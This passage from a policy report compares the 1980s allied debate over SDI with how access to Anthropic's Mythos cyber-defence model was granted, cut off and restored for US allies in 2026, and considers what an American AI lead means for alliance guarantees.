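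An ally's view of the shield can differ greatly from its view of the president, as Canada's did. Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state, and told it to pay $61 billion for a place under Golden Dome or accept statehood. In February 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney nevertheless expressed interest in joining the program. Canada already shares the air defense of North America with the United States and could expect protection. Japan also showed interest, though its summit with Trump in March produced no formal decision. European countries had less prospect of coverage, and none was planning to join as of May 2026.

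## What the debate suggests about an AI lead that protects only the patron

Golden Dome was still mostly a plan at the end of 2026, but by then the United States had another kind of protection that it could share with its allies or keep to itself. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that could outperform people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of mostly American organizations so they could repair their systems before attackers found the flaws. Several allied governments asked to join, and some were admitted. In June Washington ordered the company to shut out all foreigners.

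An AI lead is an advantage in AI large enough to change what one state can do to others or prevent them from doing. The SDI debate is relevant to such a lead if the lead makes Americans safer from an enemy who also threatens their allies. The officials and experts who argued over Mythos were discussing access to software, so the comparisons with SDI in this section are this report's inferences.

### Three kinds of AI shield

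Better software might improve a missile defense by helping to tell warheads from decoys, choosing which interceptor to send at which target, and saving some seconds against short-range missiles, which left NATO's crews too little time. Computers have done parts of this work for decades, as in the Patriot test of 1986. But software cannot replace the interceptors, and American defenses in 2026 could not stop a large Russian attack. A nearly perfect shield designed by AI is conjecture. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists one among the "superweapons" that far more capable AI might make possible. Like SDI, such a shield would cover an ally only if the patron had interceptors that could reach the missiles aimed at that ally.

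One kind of AI shield already exists, which is software repair. A model such as Mythos reads a program's code and looks for mistakes an intruder could use, and the program's maker then sends its users a patch. By October 2026, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for vetted users of Mythos, had found more than 129,000 verified flaws, according to the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*.

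A patch protects everyone who uses the software, so when a company in California repairs a web browser, a bank in Frankfurt gets the same patch as a bank in Chicago. But a German power company's own control software stays as it was unless someone has the model examine it. And until a flaw is repaired, only people who can see the findings can take precautions. In the spring of 2026 euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access for this reason. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on daily, while no European institution could see the results. Anyone who knows of an unrepaired flaw can also use it to break in, so allies had to trust the Americans to report what they found.

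The third kind, AI that could find an enemy's nuclear forces, is also conjecture. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive a first strike because the attacker does not know where they are. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, and an AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that analysts disagree about whether AI could do this. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

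Destroying missiles before launch would protect every country they threatened, but a patron with a limited number of weapons would have reason to target first the missiles that could reach its own cities. A Russian leader who expected to lose his missiles might also fire them early, and many of them can reach Europe but not America. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fear were unjustified. A rival that learned the same technique would also threaten the allies' deterrents. Britain's small submarine force would deter little if its submarines could be easily found.

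### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Britain was ahead of the other allies in getting access to Mythos. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already had access in April, when a South Korean legislator complained that his country did not, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. Japan got access after dealing directly with Washington. Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister on 12 May that her government and Japanese companies would have Mythos within two weeks. By early June the Japanese government and some banks had it, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

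On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more institutions in 15 countries. They included South Korea's internet security agency and the chipmaker Samsung, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the company also offered a place to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the two began negotiating how ENISA would keep the model secure.

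Ten days later, on 12 June, the American government stopped all of this by ordering Anthropic to suspend two models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both off for everyone, including Americans. The government's letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor.

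The Washington Post reported a different reason, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, but Anthropic then told officials about some 50 more, and they concluded that these included a South Korean telecom company they suspected of links to China. Perle had a similar motive in the 1980s when he campaigned against leaks to the Soviet Union.

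*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version of Mythos, but ENISA did not. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter cited in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) identified these partners as American. By 1 July, less than three weeks after the ban began, the government had agreed to lift the controls on both models (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

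Washington was still choosing which companies could have the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that the rules were unclear even to American companies, some of which were trying to join a "trusted partner" program for early access. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new models before Britain's institute tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason: "Because they're American companies". The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

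ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the model. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the European Commission had said which configuration ENISA was testing, according to The Next Web.

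Allies could also get some of the protection without access to the model. From August, business customers of an Anthropic security service could have Mythos 5 examine their code and send back results such as proposed patches, but they could not use the model directly, according to ITmedia AI＋'s *Anthropic、「ミュトス 5」を脆弱性スキャンに開放* (2026). This arrangement eases a worry like the American one of 1967, that allies might turn interceptors into missiles of their own, because customers who receive only patches have little to misuse.

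### What the allies asked for

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European officials at the July summit in Ankara were frustrated that Washington decided which allies could use the models, but argued about it in the corridors. Most European governments had been as discreet about SDI. This time the European Union also had legal powers, because from 2 August its AI Act allowed the Commission to enforce obligations on the makers of the most powerful models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a spokesperson had said in the spring that the Commission would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. Thirty members of the European Parliament had also pressed for ENISA to have the model. The Commission has not said whether any of this changed Anthropic's mind. The power to inspect a model for risks also does not give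 Europeans the right to use it on their own power stations.

Lim Jong-in, a South Korean professor of cybersecurity, argued in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) that Washington now treated advanced AI as a military-grade asset and would share it only with trusted countries. He wanted Seoul to use its strength in chip manufacturing to become one, and doubted that the national project to build Korean models could replace the leading foreign ones. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, said that Korea should keep cooperating but also build its own capabilities, since access to foreign models could be cut off at any time.

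Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts in other countries. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked Washington to inform them earlier if it planned anything similar, Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. NATO governments had made much the same request after Reagan's speech.

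Japanese government experts warned in August that foreign companies might suspend their services or extract Japanese data, according to the OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security* (2026), an automated news summary. They urged the government to secure continuous access and develop more AI at home. A draft national plan by Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) stressed the country's importance as a supplier of semiconductors and data center equipment. In November, during a surge in cyberattacks, Japan planned to ask American AI companies for early notice of software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*.

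These demands resemble Helmut Kohl's objection to "zones of different security" more than the decoupling argument. The allies were asking to be protected too, and none of these officials suggested that America should stay vulnerable to cyberattack for their sake. Some Americans agreed that leaving the allies out was a mistake. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the restrictions were harming American cybersecurity and that the administration needed a strategy that kept the allies' support.

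### The decoupling argument applied to AI

The decoupling argument starts from the risk that a war in Europe would spread to American soil. Patching software does not stop nuclear missiles, so this risk would remain. But patching could make a smaller kind of escalation less likely. An enemy fighting in Europe might attack American power grids through their networks to frighten Americans out of the war, or might hit them by accident, because malicious software can spread beyond its target. If AI made American networks much harder to attack than European ones, cyberattacks would be more likely to stay in Europe. Europe would then lose some coupling, but only in a part of the war that was never the main source of deterrence.

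The next premise is that the patron becomes safer. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to doubt this even for a much larger AI lead. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching complete dominance through AI could sabotage the rival's project by hacking into the computers training a new model or, at the extreme, bombing the data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If they are right, the United States could not make itself safe by racing ahead, because the race itself would bring attacks on American soil. The United States would remain exposed, which should reassure anyone who fears decoupling.

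Geoffrey Howe's worry about the years before a shield was finished also applies to an AI lead. An ally that made the chips or hosted the data centers might be among the first targets of an attack.

Sabotage may also be harder to threaten than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. A rival would have to know which project was dangerous and when to strike it, and bombing a data center in Texas could start a war with a nuclear power. The fear that might stop a president from firing missiles for Germany's sake might also stop a Chinese or Russian leader from ordering such a strike. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize some of these problems, and recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centers built far from cities, and enough openness about these sites for rivals to judge what is happening there. Their argument is mainly about superpowers and terrorists, and allies have only a small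 part in it, which includes receiving warnings of suspicious chip shipments.

Unequal protection depended on physics and geography in the 1980s, but in 2026 it depended on rules about access, which changed quickly. On 13 June hardly anyone had Mythos 5. Two weeks later some American organizations had it and foreigners did not, and by the autumn several allies had some form of access. An enemy has little basis for planning an invasion around a gap in protection that can change in an afternoon. The gap may still do lasting harm to an alliance, because the allies will remember how quickly it changed.

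A cyberwar confined to Europe was conceivable long before Mythos. Nobody seriously expected an American president to answer the disruption of a Dutch port with nuclear weapons, so there was little coupling between American and European security to lose. For an invasion, the American troops in Europe and the missiles aimed at America matter just as they did before. The prospect of a war confined to Europe would become as serious as it was in 1983 only if AI produced one of the conjectured weapons, either a shield that stopped nearly everything or a reliable way to destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground and at sea.

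The enemy also has to notice that the patron is safer. Soviet officials could have watched the United States launch interceptors into orbit. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A Russian leader might therefore think America much safer than it was and become bolder in Europe, or might miss a real change. McGeorge Bundy would have found some comfort in this uncertainty, since he thought deterrence rested on what nobody could know. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that if each government misjudges the other's AI, both may enter a war expecting to win, and one may not realize that hackers have already broken into its systems.

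### Whether a safer patron would do more

The European minister whom Perle quoted in 1984 would have wanted the United States to have an AI lead even if Europe did not share it, because a president with less to fear would find it easier to help. In the worked example, that depends on whether the patron fights for the ally's sake (the loyal patron) or to keep danger away from its own cities (the self-protecting patron).

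A software shield hardly changes either patron's decision. If cyberattacks would do 5 of the 100 units of damage the patron expects at home, and AI prevents all 5, the loyal patron's loss from fighting falls from 15 to 13.5, so it still holds back. The self-protecting patron's gain from fighting falls from 5 to 4.5, so it still fights.

The result is different for an enemy that can reach America only through computer networks, because a good software shield would remove most of the danger at home. A loyal patron would be much freer to defend an ally against a state with no long-range missiles. Japan was in a similar position toward China in 1967. But a president would fear such enemies least even without the shield, so it helps most where the guarantee was already fairly believable.

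SDI would have changed only the damage America suffered at home, but an AI lead could also change other factors in a patron's decision to go to war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-enabled drones or cyberweapons let a state defeat its opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence. If ordinary fighting brought smaller losses, both patrons would be readier to go to war. Allies that feared abandonment would welcome this, but not those that feared entrapment, as South Korea did when Trump threatened North Korea in 2017.

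AI could also change how much an ally is worth to its patron. A patron whose data centers run on Taiwanese or Korean chips has a self-interested reason to defend Taiwan or Korea. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making advanced chips in the United States, partly because of the danger of a crisis over Taiwan. Each factory that succeeds in Arizona slightly weakens the reason to defend these allies, which could leave them more exposed even if the United States built no missile defense. In the worked example, the self-protecting patron would stand aside without a shield if the ally's worth fell from 20 to 14.

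American behavior in 2026 does not settle which patron the United States resembles. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), a secondhand report in the partisan outlet Human Events, quotes the explanation "It's America making sure the technology is protected". That suggests the government was putting itself first. But keeping Mythos away from China would have protected the allies too, and a decision about software licenses is weak evidence of what a president would do in a war.

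### What is different about software

Interceptors protect a limited area, so protecting each additional country takes more of them. But once a company has trained an AI model, another government can use it for roughly the cost of the computing. Washington could therefore quickly end most of the inequality in protection against cyberattack if it wanted to.

Excluding allies from an AI lead is harder to excuse than leaving them outside a missile defense. Reagan's officials could say that Europe was difficult to defend because Soviet missiles were so close. An ally that lacked Mythos in 2026 lacked it because someone in Washington or at Anthropic had decided it should.

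Protection can be withdrawn just as quickly. A Patriot battery that an ally owns keeps working through a quarrel with Washington, at least until the ally needs spare parts, whereas Anthropic began removing its models on the day the order came. Flaws that users had already repaired stayed repaired, so an allied bank did not lose all its protection at once, but new programs bring new flaws. An ally that has built its cyber defenses around an American model may go along with Washington in other disputes to avoid losing it. A second supplier helps when one company is reluctant, as ENISA found while its talks with Anthropic dragged on, but not when both suppliers are American and the same government can stop them.

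Geography matters much less for software than it did for missiles. A hacker can attack Hamburg and Chicago from the same desk, whereas the SS-21 could reach West Germany but not the United States. But Europe, unlike the United States, still has the Russian army next door. If AI ever neutralized nuclear missiles on all sides, that army would matter more, as critics of SDI said Soviet tanks would.

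The allies also have more to bargain with than Europeans did over SDI. Lim proposes using Korean chips as leverage. An open threat would be risky, because an embargo would hurt Korean exporters too, so the chips are more convincing as a reminder that America needs Korea. Britain contributes expertise. Its AI Security Institute joined American officials and private testers in spending thousands of hours looking for holes in Fable 5's safeguards before its release. If the White House had kept new models away from British testers, it would have lost their help.

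An AI lead may not last long enough to change an alliance. A shield like Reagan's would have given governments years to adjust their armies and treaties. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think spies would soon erase any advantage in AI. Within the United States, OpenAI was claiming by September that GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Anthropic's models, only five months after the announcement of Mythos. That is not direct evidence of how soon Russia or China could catch up. But a president would be unwise to bring troops home from Germany because of a lead that might be gone soon after they returned.

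### Whether a dominant America could make believable promises

A lasting lead would raise the question of whether others could trust American promises once nobody could punish the United States for breaking them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), researchers at the AI policy groups GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, study this question for America's adversaries. They doubt that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely, because that would require reducing the harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. But Russia or China might fear such an advantage enough to start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could convince them that it would never threaten their survival, even if it became able to.

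Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a believable promise of restraint. First, a large shift in power could make any penalty for breaking the promise look small. A government that means harm can promise restraint, wait until it is dominant and then do as it likes. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and power may change the people who hold it. Public promises work partly because other countries can retaliate later, and a dominant country may have no reason to fear retaliation. Patell and Guest conclude that a believable promise would be difficult if everyone were certain that America would become dominant. It would be easier if adversaries were unsure, since they would then need only enough reassurance to keep them from starting a war.

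Their paper is about reassuring adversaries, so applying it to allies is an inference. Both obstacles seem at least as serious for allies. The United States has kept its promises to Europe and Japan partly because it needed their bases, markets and soldiers, and a country with overwhelming AI might need them less. Intentions can also change with an election. When Reagan told the allies in 1983 that their safety and America's were one, he could hardly speak for a president in the next century, when the shield might be ready.

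Allies also want a harder promise than adversaries do, because they want the United States to run risks for them, not just to refrain from doing something. The two promises can conflict. NATO's deterrent has always included a threat to devastate the Soviet Union, and later Russia, in reply to an attack on Europe. A pledge never to endanger Russia's survival would undo that threat unless it made an exception for retaliation. The allies would insist on the exception, which would give Russia reason to be less reassured by the pledge.

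Measures that remove a choice, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, are more promising than those that attach a penalty to it. American troops in Germany came close to doing this during the Cold War. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be to let an ally run a copy of the strongest model on its own computers, so that Washington could not switch it off. But the copy could be stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues want tight security around the files that make up the most capable models, and in June 2026 American officials reportedly cut off every foreign user after becoming suspicious of a single company. They would probably refuse to allow a copy in Seoul or Berlin because it would be out of their reach, even though that is what would reassure the ally.
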